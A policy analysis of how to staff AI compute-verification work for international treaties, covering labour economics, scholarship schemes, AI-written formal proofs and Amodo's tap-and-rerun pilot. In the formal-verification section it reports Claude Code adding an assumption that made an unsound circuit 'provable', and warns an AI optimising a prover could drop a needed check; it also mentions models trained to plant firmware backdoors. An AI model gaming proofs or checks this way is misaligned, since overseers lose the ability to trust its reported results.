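LawAI's most far-reaching proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Specialists would keep their normal jobs but be vetted in advance and train together regularly. They would have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. LawAI also suggests contracts that keep experts on call, faster temporary clearances and a new power to hire people from industry.

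Members of a reserve could inspect seals, look for hidden changes to a server or spend a month attacking a prototype, though nobody could design a secure enclosure during a three-week call-up. A reserve does not increase the number of specialists, but for this work it can recruit people the verification field could never afford to employ, because a chip-security engineer would keep the salary and most of the shares from their regular job. A corps of 50 hardware specialists would take between 0.5% and 2.5% of the pool estimated earlier. It should avoid recruiting the 15 or so engineers who already work on verification full time, since calling up even five of them in an emergency could stop work on equipment the inspectors need.

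## Whether money enlarges a specialist workforce: evidence from other fields

The programmes for AI verification are too new to show whether money can enlarge the field. But governments have paid for more scientists and engineers for decades, and economists have found that some of the money raised the pay of people who already had the jobs.

How much extra funding enlarges a specialist workforce depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which the number of specialists rises when their pay rises by 1%. Suppose a field has 100 specialists who each earn $200,000, and funders raise the total wage bill by 20%, from $20 million to $24 million.

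| Specialists afterwards | Pay per person | Elasticity | Share of the extra $4 million that goes to the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $240,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 102 | $235,300 | 0.1 | 88% |
| 110 | $218,200 | 1.1 | 45% |
| 120 | $200,000 | Unlimited | 0% |

If only two people join, each effectively costs the funders $2 million a year, because everyone else gets a raise too. The elasticity of labor supply is usually low at first and rises later, because higher pay can't produce new graduates in the same year.

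### What research spending did to scientists' pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in American research spending, most of which goes to salaries. He compared changes in federal spending with the wages that scientists and engineers reported in a large household survey. His data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Postrel, 1999), a magazine article about the study.

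Between 1980 and 1984, during a defence build-up, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%, according to Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*. Postrel reports that pay also rose for electrical, mechanical and metallurgical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. This pattern makes it more likely that federal money caused the raises, since a general boom should have helped both groups. However, swings in oil prices also affected demand for mining and chemical engineers in those years, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of federal spending.

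Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of research policy's effects may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a planner who expects a grant programme to buy ten person-years of extra research will get about seven. Postrel writes that most of the money goes into salaries, but Goolsbee claims only "a significant fraction" in his own summary.

Newer work is more favourable to public spending, at least in the long run. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examines the effects of significant postwar changes in the research budgets of five large federal agencies. Increases in non-defence budgets led to more innovation and, eventually, to higher business productivity, with an implied return of 140% to 210%. Those gains would be hard to explain if all the money had gone into raises. But they don't refute Goolsbee, who measured pay and whose strongest results were for defence,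 since spending can raise wages first and still produce more research later.

### A small buyer in a large market

Goolsbee's result does not apply directly to AI verification. He studied a government that pays for a large part of a country's research. A verification funder is far smaller and can hire people without noticeably changing what their profession earns.

A small field can hire many more specialists for a small increase in pay, even if the total number of specialists in the world is nearly fixed. On the low estimate, there are 2,000 hardware security specialists, so hiring 50 of them at current pay would add demand equal to 2.5% of the pool's total wage bill. If supply were completely fixed and all the extra demand went into wages, pay across the pool would rise by only about 2.5%, while the number of full-time verification engineers would more than quadruple, from about 15 to 65.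 With a pool of 11,000, pay would rise by less than half a percent.

Romer considers this kind of argument as a defence of targeted grants, which can increase employment at the firms that receive them at the expense of others. He is sceptical of it as national policy, because officials would have to know better than the market where scientists should work. A verification funder has already made that judgement. The grant is meant to move an engineer from payment cards to treaty hardware, and the funder has accepted the loss to the payment-card company.

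The same effect can still do harm within the field. If a new verification project hires three engineers away from existing projects by paying more, the field gains no engineers, and the other projects must match the offer or lose people. A funder could check for this by asking each grantee where its new staff worked before. The supply of the very best designers of sealed enclosures may be close to fixed, as in the first row of the table, because the projects in even a small field want to hire a large share of them.

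Money for equipment avoids much of the problem. Romer points out that subsidising equipment directly is a cheaper way to give researchers more of it than subsidising research in general. Equipment made up only 5% to 7% of research spending in American universities in the 1990s. The share should probably be much higher in AI verification, where one rack costs as much as employing several engineers.

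Small-business grants, which the Institute for Progress has suggested for verification start-ups, have a mixed record. Romer cites a study by Josh Lerner in which firms that won such grants grew faster than similar firms without them. The winners may have been better companies to begin with, because the agencies chose them for their promise. Scott Wallsten found that winners seemed to use the grants in place of other money, with little or no increase in research spending. A start-up with paying customers could do the same with a verification grant, so the grant should fund work that those customers would not pay for.

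### Paying for training instead of jobs

Romer's main complaint was that American policy subsidised demand for scientists and neglected supply. Tax credits and grants gave companies more money to hire with, but no one had checked whether universities would train more people in response, and Romer had several reasons to doubt that they would.

One problem was that students couldn't see what they would earn. Romer had an assistant begin applications to the top ten graduate programmes in each of six scientific and engineering fields. None of the 60 programmes sent information on the distribution of graduates' salaries, even after a second request, whereas seven of ten business schools included salary information in their first packet. Higher pay can't attract students who never hear about it, and verification jobs can't attract them if no university careers office knows the jobs exist.

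Universities also had little incentive to expand science teaching. Among white students at American universities, 9% of those entering planned to major in engineering, but only 5% of those graduating had done so. The number of undergraduate engineering degrees was the same in 1995 as in 1981, despite the rise of the personal computer in between.

Foreign students responded much faster. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of American citizens earning science and engineering doctorates each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number of non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Immigration was therefore the most elastic part of the supply, and the visa rules introduced in 2025 restrict it.

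The supply of scientists and engineers can grow a lot over a generation. In Britain, the proportion of 24-year-olds with a degree in natural science or engineering rose from 2.9% in 1975 to 8.5% by the time Romer wrote. Romer also credits the US government with helping to create computer science as an academic discipline in the 1960s, and he thought the benefits were still growing 40 years later. This is the most encouraging precedent for verification, because computer science hardly existed as a field when the funding began. But computers already had buyers, and graduates could choose among many employers.

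Romer's figures on doctorates show training growing faster than jobs. Universities paid many doctoral students out of professors' research grants, so when the grants grew, the number of students did too, whether or not anyone planned to hire them. In the early 1980s, American universities employed about 17,000 scientists and engineers who had finished their doctorates within the previous three years, about half of them in faculty posts. By 1995 they employed 23,000 such recent graduates, but the number in faculty posts was still about 8,500, so all the growth was in temporary and other non-faculty jobs. In the life sciences, the share of PhDs without a permanent full-time science job five or six years after graduating rose from 11% in 1973 to 39% in 1995.

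A hardware security PhD is unlikely to end up in that position, because chipmakers want the skill. Graduates who find no opening in verification will probably go to industry. They would still enlarge the specialist pool, and some might come back, but the funder shouldn't count them as verification engineers.

Some evidence also suggests that people don't choose jobs for money alone. Romer cites research by Scott Stern, who found that new PhDs would accept substantially lower wages to keep doing science. That should help an employer that lets its engineers publish. But Stern's subjects were choosing among research jobs, and an engineer with a family and ten years at Nvidia may be less willing to accept lower pay.

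As a remedy, Romer proposed that the government offer a randomly chosen group of promising high-school students $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, provided they first got a degree in science or engineering. Comparing them later with the students who received no offer would show how many scientists the money had added. Verification fellowships with more good applicants than places could run a similar test by filling the last few places by lottery, although with groups of ten or twenty, meaningful results would take a long time.

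### What it costs to change a researcher's direction

Training new specialists takes too long for a treaty in the next few years, so the field depends mostly on people who already have a speciality. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. He used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, which offers general grants and also invites applications on particular topics. Myers measured how similar each topic was to each scientist's earlier work, then used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to infer how they weighed familiarity with a topic against money. His model accounted for competition, since more money also attracts more applicants.

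Larger budgets attracted more applicants, but familiarity had a much larger effect. Being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

According to the abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's work by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract replaces those figures with "a substantial amount of funding in expectation". The funding is "in expectation" because applicants may well be turned down. They discount the money for that risk, so a firm job offer should move people for less money than a competition does.

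Myers concludes that the scientists who pursued targeted grants seemed to be more productive, which may more than offset the cost of attracting them. In the draft, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research had been about equal.

Changing fields may be easier or harder for chip engineers than for the medical researchers Myers studied. A professor who changes topic gives up a reputation, a trained team and perhaps specialised equipment. An engineer who moves from games consoles to treaty verification devices can keep using the same skills, so the change may be smaller than it looks. But the engineer usually has to change employer as well, which Myers's scientists did not, and his estimates don't include the value of unvested shares that an engineer could forfeit by leaving.

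Funders are likely to attract more proposals if they ask for work that resembles what people already do. The 35 proposals that the Confidential Computing Consortium received for two small grants are consistent with this, since they came from people who were already working on something similar. A call for attacks on the attestation of a leading AI chip might bring dozens of proposals, because side-channel researchers already publish similar work. Almost nobody has recently worked on enclosures that a hostile state can't open without being noticed, so a funder could start people on attestation attacks and offer the enclosure work to those who do well.

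### CyberCorps: a scholarship with a job attached

The US government's CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service program pays tuition and a stipend for up to three years of a cybersecurity degree. In return, students work in government cybersecurity for as long as the scholarship lasted. Students who don't must repay the money.

The CyberCorps Scholarship for Service program worked well by its own measures for two decades. It enrolled its first 31 students in 2001. By October 2023, 5,573 students had enrolled and 4,512 had graduated, and 94% of graduates had found a qualifying post, according to NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2023 Biennial Report* (2024). The National Security Agency had hired 762 of them. Among those first employed since 2012, 83% started work within six months of graduating. Pay was not the attraction. Graduates from 2018 to 2023 earned $80,923 on average, and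 those with doctorates earned $105,819.

Retention is harder to judge. NSF reports a survey of graduates who had completed their service between one and eight years earlier:

| Time in first post | Share of graduates |
|---|---|
| Up to one year | 11.6% |
| Two years | 23.5% |
| Three years | 25.4% |
| Four to seven years | 8.2% |
| Still in the same post | 31.3% |

About 60% had left their first post by the end of the third year, roughly when the longest obligations end. The survey counted any departure from that post, even a move from the NSA to the Department of Energy, so the true loss to government must be smaller. The figures also can't show how many would have joined the government without a scholarship. For *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*, CyberScoop interviewed some participants who had always wanted a government career and others who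 had only wanted help paying for a degree.

Federal hiring freezes then reduced the jobs open to CyberCorps students. *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (Route Fifty, 2025) reports that agencies including NASA withdrew job offers from February 2025, and that in August organisers told universities the next annual career fair was cancelled. The NSA, the largest single recruiter, was also under a hiring freeze, according to *Letter to SecDef re Cyber Service Academy* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2025). Graduates have 18 months to find a qualifying job before the scholarship becomes a loan, and work for a government contractor doesn't count. One master's student who already owed more than $100,000 faced another $150,000 of debt. An official email advised students to "get creative". About 250 students organised to seek relief.

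CyberCorps placements had not improved much by spring 2026. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had promised internships to 100 CyberCorps students in December 2025, but it cancelled them when its parent department ran out of funding, Cybersecurity Dive reported. It was the second year of disruption, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA cancels CyberCorps summer internship hiring amid DHS shutdown* (2026). The programme's administrators promised to postpone the deadlines for everyone affected, and as of late 2025 no one had yet been moved to repayment, according to MeriTalk's *OPM, NSF Defer Job Obligations for CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown*. In 2026 CyberScoop described a growing backlog of graduates without posts.

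The damage may outlast the freeze because professors nominate the students. A former White House official told Route Fifty that professors may hesitate to nominate their best students if the scheme could leave those students in debt. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has urged the government to reduce uncertainty about hiring and work harder to keep recipients.

CyberCorps is good evidence that scholarships can fill existing jobs, but much weaker evidence that they can create a profession. The programme placed thousands of graduates in agencies that already had cybersecurity departments, managers and budgets. When those agencies stopped hiring, it kept training people for whom there was no work. AI verification would face much the same risk from the start, because its few employers could lose their funding before a student finishes a degree.

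Copying the repayment clause would therefore be reckless. A verification scholarship could cancel the debt if no suitable post exists, as some CyberCorps students have requested for themselves. Better still, an employer could commit to a post before the funder awards the scholarship. This would limit the number of students to the number of promised jobs, a disadvantage if the funder wants to prepare for a treaty that doesn't exist yet.

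The level of training is also a poor match. Only 5.4% of the 2022–23 graduates earned doctorates, and computer science was the most common subject. The defence department budgets more than $100,000 a year for each place in its own version of the scheme, so ten students for three years would cost more than $3 million, not including any training in opening chips. Still, such a scheme could suit firmware engineers, who rarely need a doctorate. The government has renamed the programme CyberAICorps and extended it to the security of AI systems, and NSF announced the first awards in July 2026. A university could try to use it for AI hardware security without waiting for a new programme, though the students would have to be American citizens or permanent residents.

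### Nuclear verification: the laboratories came first

The closest precedent by subject is a set of university consortia funded by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and for research on detecting other countries' weapons programmes. The University of California, Berkeley, has led one since 2011. The University of Michigan led the Consortium for Verification Technology from 2014 and a successor from 2019. The Georgia Institute of Technology also began leading a consortium in 2019. Each started with a five-year grant of about $25 million, shared among its members. Students work on problems such as detecting hidden nuclear material, spend time at the national laboratories and get to know potential employers.

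If a consortium spent 60% of a $5 million annual grant on doctoral students, at $100,000 a year each including tuition and overheads, it could support about 30 at a time. With five years per doctorate, about six would graduate each year, which would be trivial for cybersecurity but would transform AI verification. The funding for one such consortium would also exceed Milton's highest estimate of total spending so far on technical verification for international agreements.

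The consortia aim to send these students to laboratories such as Los Alamos or Lawrence Livermore, but counting how many arrive there would overstate the consortia's effect. Students who choose a doctorate in nuclear detection are already likely to want a laboratory job, and the laboratories would have recruited some of them anyway. It would be more useful to compare them with similar nuclear engineering students at universities outside the consortia.

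Even a good result would be due in large part to the laboratories. They had worked on detecting nuclear tests since around 1960, half a century before the first of these consortia. They had permanent budgets, radioactive samples, senior staff who could supervise students, and a steady need to replace people who retired. AI verification has no such institution. A consortium of universities could be training its first engineers, six a year, by the early 2030s, but they would stay in the field only if a shared testbed with permanent staff existed by then. The testbed could also start hiring experienced engineers from industry years before the first student graduated.

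## Ways to need fewer specialists

Specialists take years to train and are expensive to recruit, so a verification project also has good reason to try to need fewer of them. It could give some of the work to AI, choose equipment that ordinary engineers can build, or hire outside experts for a few weeks at a time.

### Proofs that AI can write

AI has made the most visible progress in formal verification. To prove a program correct, an engineer writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and then a proof that the program always does it. A small piece of software called a proof checker verifies the proof line by line. Until recently, writing the proof was most of the work.

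The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls everything else. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day per line of code. At that rate, 10,000 lines of firmware for a verification device would take 23 person-years. The 15 or so full-time engineers in the verification field would need a year and a half to do this, even if all of them could write such proofs. Kleppmann thinks perhaps a few hundred people in the world can write them, though he calls this a wild guess.

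Large specifications take disproportionately more labour to verify. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of research on verified software, describes studies of seL4 in which labour rose in proportion to the length of the proof, which rose with the square of the length of the property being proved. A property twice as long would therefore take roughly four times the labour.

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make these proofs much cheaper. AI suits the task because the checker rejects any invalid proof, and the AI can then try again. Nine months later, dozens of AI agents running an Anthropic research model produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They wrote 13 million lines in 11 days with limited human guidance, according to Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026). 智东西's Chinese-language report *刚刚，Claude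 11天验完费马大定理* (2026) says that the researcher Tianyi Peng started the project and that the final proof used about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been formalising the theorem by a more modern route, congratulated Anthropic on finishing before him in Xena's *FLT* (2026). A team of 1,000 agents has since reproduced the result, according to Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

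The Fermat proof is 65 times as long as seL4's, but it would not necessarily have taken people 65 times the work. The agents started from a proof that mathematicians had already published, and their 13 million lines are not concise. Fermat's theorem is also unusually easy to state, so anyone who remembers school algebra can check that the computer was given the right claim, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The specification of a secure device is far longer, and a mistake in it is easy to miss.

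A project on ordinary software is closer to what AI verification needs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, or about 1.5 million per library. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company.

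These proofs apply to the compiled code, which is useful for a treaty because a device runs compiled code and its attestation report measures that code. The two sides then don't also have to trust the compiler. But a security property covers only part of what a program should do. A hashing program that never accesses memory it shouldn't could still skip every tenth packet.

### Chip logic and proof circuits

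There is less evidence on chips. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person directing a group of AI agents whose designs and mathematical claims must all pass a proof checker. It concludes that at the speed AI works, machine checking raises productivity instead of slowing the work down. This is encouraging for a small team that wants to design a guarantee processor. However, the person directing the agents is a formal-methods specialist, and the paper doesn't claim that others would get the same results. It shows that AI can make a specialist more productive, but not that a team could do without one.

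*Comparison of formal verification frameworks for arithmetic circuits*, by zkSecurity, a company that audits zero-knowledge proof systems, describes a test of the AI coding tool Claude Code. A researcher asked it to build and verify two small circuits, the sets of equations that a zero-knowledge proof relies on. One tests whether a number is zero, and the other multiplies 32 pairs of numbers and adds up the results. He estimated that, with one set of tools, Claude Code made him about 100 times faster at stating and proving that a circuit was correct.

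With another set of tools, Claude Code left out a constraint in the second circuit and then couldn't prove the circuit sound. It added an assumption that the result was the intended one instead of repairing the circuit. A proof checker accepts this because the conclusion follows from the assumption. The researcher noticed and finished the proof himself. AI has improved quickly and newer models should make this mistake less often, but someone still has to read the assumptions, and that person has to know how a cheater could exploit a missing constraint.

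AI should be good at speeding up provers, because an agent can measure each new version and keep the fastest. There is little public evidence yet of AI doing this for neural-network proofs. An agent could also make a prover faster by removing a necessary check, and honest proofs would still pass. A team that lets AI optimise its prover would therefore need to pair every speed test with attempts to prove something false.

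Practitioners' complaints suggest where AI will help most. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) draws on interviews with 30 people who do formal verification in industry and universities. They had difficulty with the expertise required, keeping proofs up to date, controlling automated tools and using the software at all. AI already helps with updates. When the zkSecurity researcher changed the size of a table in one project, Claude Code was repairing the broken proofs before he understood why they had broken. But AI may make automated tools harder to control, because engineers will struggle to see why a million-line proof fails if they didn't write it.

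### Attackers have the same tools

AI can also find software flaws without formal proofs. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic said that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One bug that Anthropic's models reportedly found had been in the Linux kernel since 2003, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. A small verification project can now use AI to search its firmware for bugs more thoroughly than any human testers it could have afforded.

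A state that wants to cheat can also use AI. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that a Chinese state-sponsored group probably used Claude Code to run an espionage campaign. FlexHEG's design would have to be public, so an attacker's AI could study all of it.

The defender can search for bugs first and fix them before the device ships. But code in read-only memory can never change, and a device installed in 2028 might still be in use in 2035, when attackers will have much better AI. For the permanent parts of a device, a proof is therefore more valuable than a bug search. If the proof rules out a class of error, no future model can find an example of it. seL4 suggests that it was already feasible to prove a few thousand lines of such code correct, and AI now makes this practical for a team without a proof expert on its permanent staff.

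### What AI leaves for people to do

A proof applies only when its assumptions hold. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), every proof about software depends on the chosen property, a model of the system, some assumptions and simplifications, and a match between the formal version and the system in use. Suppose an AI proves that secure boot never runs firmware with a bad signature. The proof probably assumes that the processor carries out every instruction, which a voltage glitch can prevent. To notice this gap, a team needs someone who has attacked real chips.

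Choosing which property to verify is partly political. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo wants companies and governments to decide which claims about AI development matter most, because some of its tools work for several claims and others for only one. The rule "no training on these chips" leaves unclear whether adjusting a model for one customer counts as training. AI can draft one version that allows such adjustments and another that bans them, but the US and Chinese governments have to choose between them, and each will want its own technical advisers to explain what it would be giving up.

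Kleppmann accepts that writing specifications will still take expertise but expects it to be far quicker than writing proofs. That seems right for most software. A treaty specification may be an exception, because the other side benefits from wording that leaves it a loophole.

AI can't speed up physical tests much either. To learn whether a mesh still works after six months in a hot server, someone has to leave it there for six months, or test it for less time at a higher temperature and justify treating the results as equivalent. Simulations, which AI may make easier to set up, can reduce the number of failed samples. But a chip still takes months to manufacture, and a skilled person still has to drill into the enclosure by hand.

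A rival state has good reason to accept the proofs in a design that AI helped to write. A proof checker is small, so each side could write its own and run it on its own computers, without having to trust the AI that produced the proof. Human experts can't offer that kind of assurance, and the Chinese government would put little trust in an American expert's word that a design is sound.

The rest of the design is harder to accept, because a device can satisfy every proven property and still leak information in a way none of them covers. If an American company's model wrote the firmware, Chinese reviewers would have to consider whether the company had trained the model to insert a backdoor. They would probably have Chinese models attack the code and would want Chinese engineers to judge the results. AI could therefore reduce the number of people needed to build a device much more than the number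 needed to approve it.

### Amodo's pilot

Simpler equipment avoids many of these problems. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets a lower standard than a perfectly secure device, requiring only that cheating be very likely to be detected or too small to matter. Several imperfect checks together can meet that standard. Harack and colleagues similarly propose combining single-purpose hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified, and think that regulating data centres this way could be possible within a few years.

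Amodo's pilot, the most concrete example of the approach, combines network taps with a method called DiFR (divergence from reference) on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. With these tools, a check on a chatbot's answers would work roughly as follows.

The Prover declares which model is running, and with which software and settings. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so the Prover also has to supply the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices.

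The taps copy questions and answers as they pass through the network, and another device hashes the packets. The Prover keeps the original data.

The Verifier checks a random sample of the records. If 300 checks find no false records, it can be 95% confident that less than 1% of all the records are false. Whether 1% is small enough depends on the agreement. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% of the records could represent the output of 1,000 chips.

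A separate cluster that both sides trust can load the declared model and rerun a sample of the work with the same seed. Some outputs will differ because of rounding, even if the declaration is honest.

DiFR measures how far the original answer departs from the second run. Suppose an honest server differs on 1% of tokens and a server secretly running a cheaper model differs on 5%. Over 1,000 tokens, the honest server would average 10 differences and the other 50, so a limit of 25 would separate them almost perfectly. A Prover who knows the limit will try to stay just under it, so setting it takes a good statistician.

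These steps check only the traffic that passes the taps. A chip that trains a secret model and sends nothing out would go undetected, so Amodo is also working on power analysis and memory wipes. A memory wipe fills a chip's memory with random data and then requires the chip to return parts of it. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, and if random data fills nearly all of it, there is no room for a large hidden model. The Verifier also has to time the replies, because a cheater could store the random data on another machine and fetch it when asked. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a scheme that uses such memory tests to help show what a data centre is doing, without replacing its hardware.

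The pilot needs no custom AI chip and no enclosure that destroys itself. It still needs quite a range of people:

| Part of the pilot | Skills needed | Where to find them |
|---|---|---|
| Taps and packet hashing | FPGA, network and optical engineering | High-frequency trading, telecoms |
| Repeating the work and comparing answers | Machine-learning systems engineering, statistics | AI companies, universities |
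| Memory wipes | Low-level GPU programming, timing analysis | Chipmakers, games and scientific computing |
| Power analysis | Analog engineering, machine learning | Electronics firms, side-channel laboratories |
| Securing the trusted cluster | Server security, seals and physical monitoring | Cloud companies, nuclear inspection |
| Attacking the whole system | Red-teaming against a state-level opponent | Few places outside government |

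Most of these people, except the red-teamers, could come from other industries. Securing the trusted cluster is harder than it looks because the cluster would hold the Prover's model weights, while the Verifier relies on it for an accurate answer. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* bases the security of both the taps and the cluster on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring. Two sets of ordinary machines, one chosen by each side, can check each other's results. This avoids having to build a chip that both sides trust, but people still have to check that no extra cable leaves the room.

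Re-running also works better for checking a model's answers than for checking its training. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that two runs of the same training procedure normally end with different weights, so a mismatch between their hashes proves nothing. It suggests using hashes for the repeatable stages, such as preparing the data, and attestation for the training itself. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues made training repeatable on a single server's worth of chips with a modest loss of speed, so it is not inherently unrepeatable. Doing the same across a large data centre would take machine-learning systems engineers who know the training software in detail, and AI companies pay them extremely well.

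Power sensors require the least from the data centre's owner, because an engineer can clamp a meter around a supply cable without opening a server. According to the AViD account, outside measurements should resist some kinds of manipulation better than a chip's own reports when the adversary controls the building. But given the weak limit that Kimpson and colleagues found, a sensor can reduce the burden on the other checks but not replace them. Its designers also have to convince the Prover that it records no more than they claim, and publishing the design would help.

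Simple equipment could give the scarcer specialists time to finish stronger security features inside the chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that measures such as re-running outputs might take around a year to put in place, and that developers might need at least another year to find ways around them. That would give governments about two years to work on the chips. The estimate for developers assumes that AI isn't rapidly speeding up AI research, which is no longer safe to assume. If AI helps developers get around the simple measures in a few months, the specialists will have much less time.

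### Hiring expertise by the week

A project that needs an expert attacker for only one month a year should share one with other projects rather than employ one all year. Milton counted fewer than a dozen verification projects. If there are eleven and each needs a month of attacks a year, one person could in principle serve them all, while they would need eleven people if each project hired its own.

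Contracting can save money too. An engineer with a $180,000 salary costs about $234,000 a year with overheads. If a specialist firm charged $10,000 a week for one person, eight weeks would cost $80,000, and a permanent employee would be cheaper only if the project had more than 23 weeks of work. The firm would also bring its own laser station, which a small project could hardly justify buying for eight weeks' use.

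Lucid Computing's testbed, a set of instrumented server racks inside a research cluster, shows how to arrange independent testing. A government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, because a company that pays for its own test can choose an easy one or keep quiet about a bad result. Lucid gets access to attackers it would struggle to recruit in exchange for letting the red team use racks it would struggle to buy. Other projects can learn from the published failures without repeating the work.

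The arrangement has limits as a model for a treaty. A red team funded by one government may satisfy that government and its allies, but the other side will want to run its own attacks, perhaps on the same racks. Testers who report to a government might also find a flaw that its intelligence agencies would prefer to keep secret for their own use. An agreement could require both red teams to disclose what they find, though neither side could be sure the other had disclosed everything.

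One attacker also can't serve eleven projects if they all finish a prototype in the same month, and a sudden treaty negotiation would make all of them need testing at once. A single shared team could miss the same weakness in all eleven devices. Two or three teams with different backgrounds would be safer and would still require far fewer people than one permanent attacker per project.

An engineering firm such as Amodo already has a team that can build hardware. A funder can pay it for a tap or a sensor without first persuading an FPGA engineer, an analog engineer and a mechanical engineer to leave their jobs for a new non-profit. The firm may be able to give its engineers other work between grants, so the project doesn't lose them when money is late. But when a contract ends, much of what the engineers learned stays with the firm. The funder should insist on open designs and test records,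 and on some of the firm's time to explain them to whoever continues the work.

The project also needs at least one person on staff who can write a sensible contract and judge the result. An experienced client would ask how many hours an attacker with the full plans and ten sample devices would need to extract the signing key. A client who asks only whether the device is secure might receive a long report on its web interface. Contracting doesn't add specialists, since the firm recruits from the same few thousand as everyone else, but it uses their time better.

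### Which jobs shrink

Petrie and Aarne's labour estimates for FlexHEG give a rough idea of how the mix of labour needed would change if AI tools cut software work by three-quarters and guarantee processor work by half, but saved nothing on the enclosure. Nobody has measured these savings, so the assumed figures could be too high or too low.

| Project | Original estimate, person-years | With the assumed savings |
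|---|---|---|
| Verified log of what the chips computed | About 24 | 6 |
| Automatic checks on that log | 4–14 | 1–3.5 |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 | 6–22 |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 | 2–10 |
| Total | 42–92 | 15–41.5 |

The total falls by more than half, while the enclosure's share rises from 5–11% to 13–24%. The real shift would be larger, because the original figures leave out both an enclosure that can resist a state and most of the attacks needed to test one.

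The specialists who are easiest to replace are those who write proofs by hand. Kleppmann puts their number at a few hundred, and their scarcity may have been one of the tightest constraints in 2025. A team can now get by with one of them, or with a good engineer who consults one. Demand should also fall for programmers who write circuits for zero-knowledge proofs and for firmware engineers who do routine work. Using network taps and re-running computations reduces the need for chip designers, at least in the first systems.

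Demand won't fall much for people who can open a sealed device, read a chip layer by layer, or tell from experience which glue will fail in a hot server. Proof auditors who know both cryptography and machine learning may become more valuable, since AI will produce many more provers and someone has to check what each proof leaves out. Red teams will have more designs to attack, and each side of a treaty will want its own red team.

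AI could also make it harder to train these specialists. Firmware engineers become good at reviewing secure boot code by writing it for several years and having a senior colleague catch their mistakes. If AI writes the code, employers have less reason to hire beginners, and in ten years there may be few people left who can tell when the AI is wrong. A project could give some of the work to junior engineers and have them compare their version with the AI's. That would be slower than using AI alone, and a funder would have to agree to pay for it.
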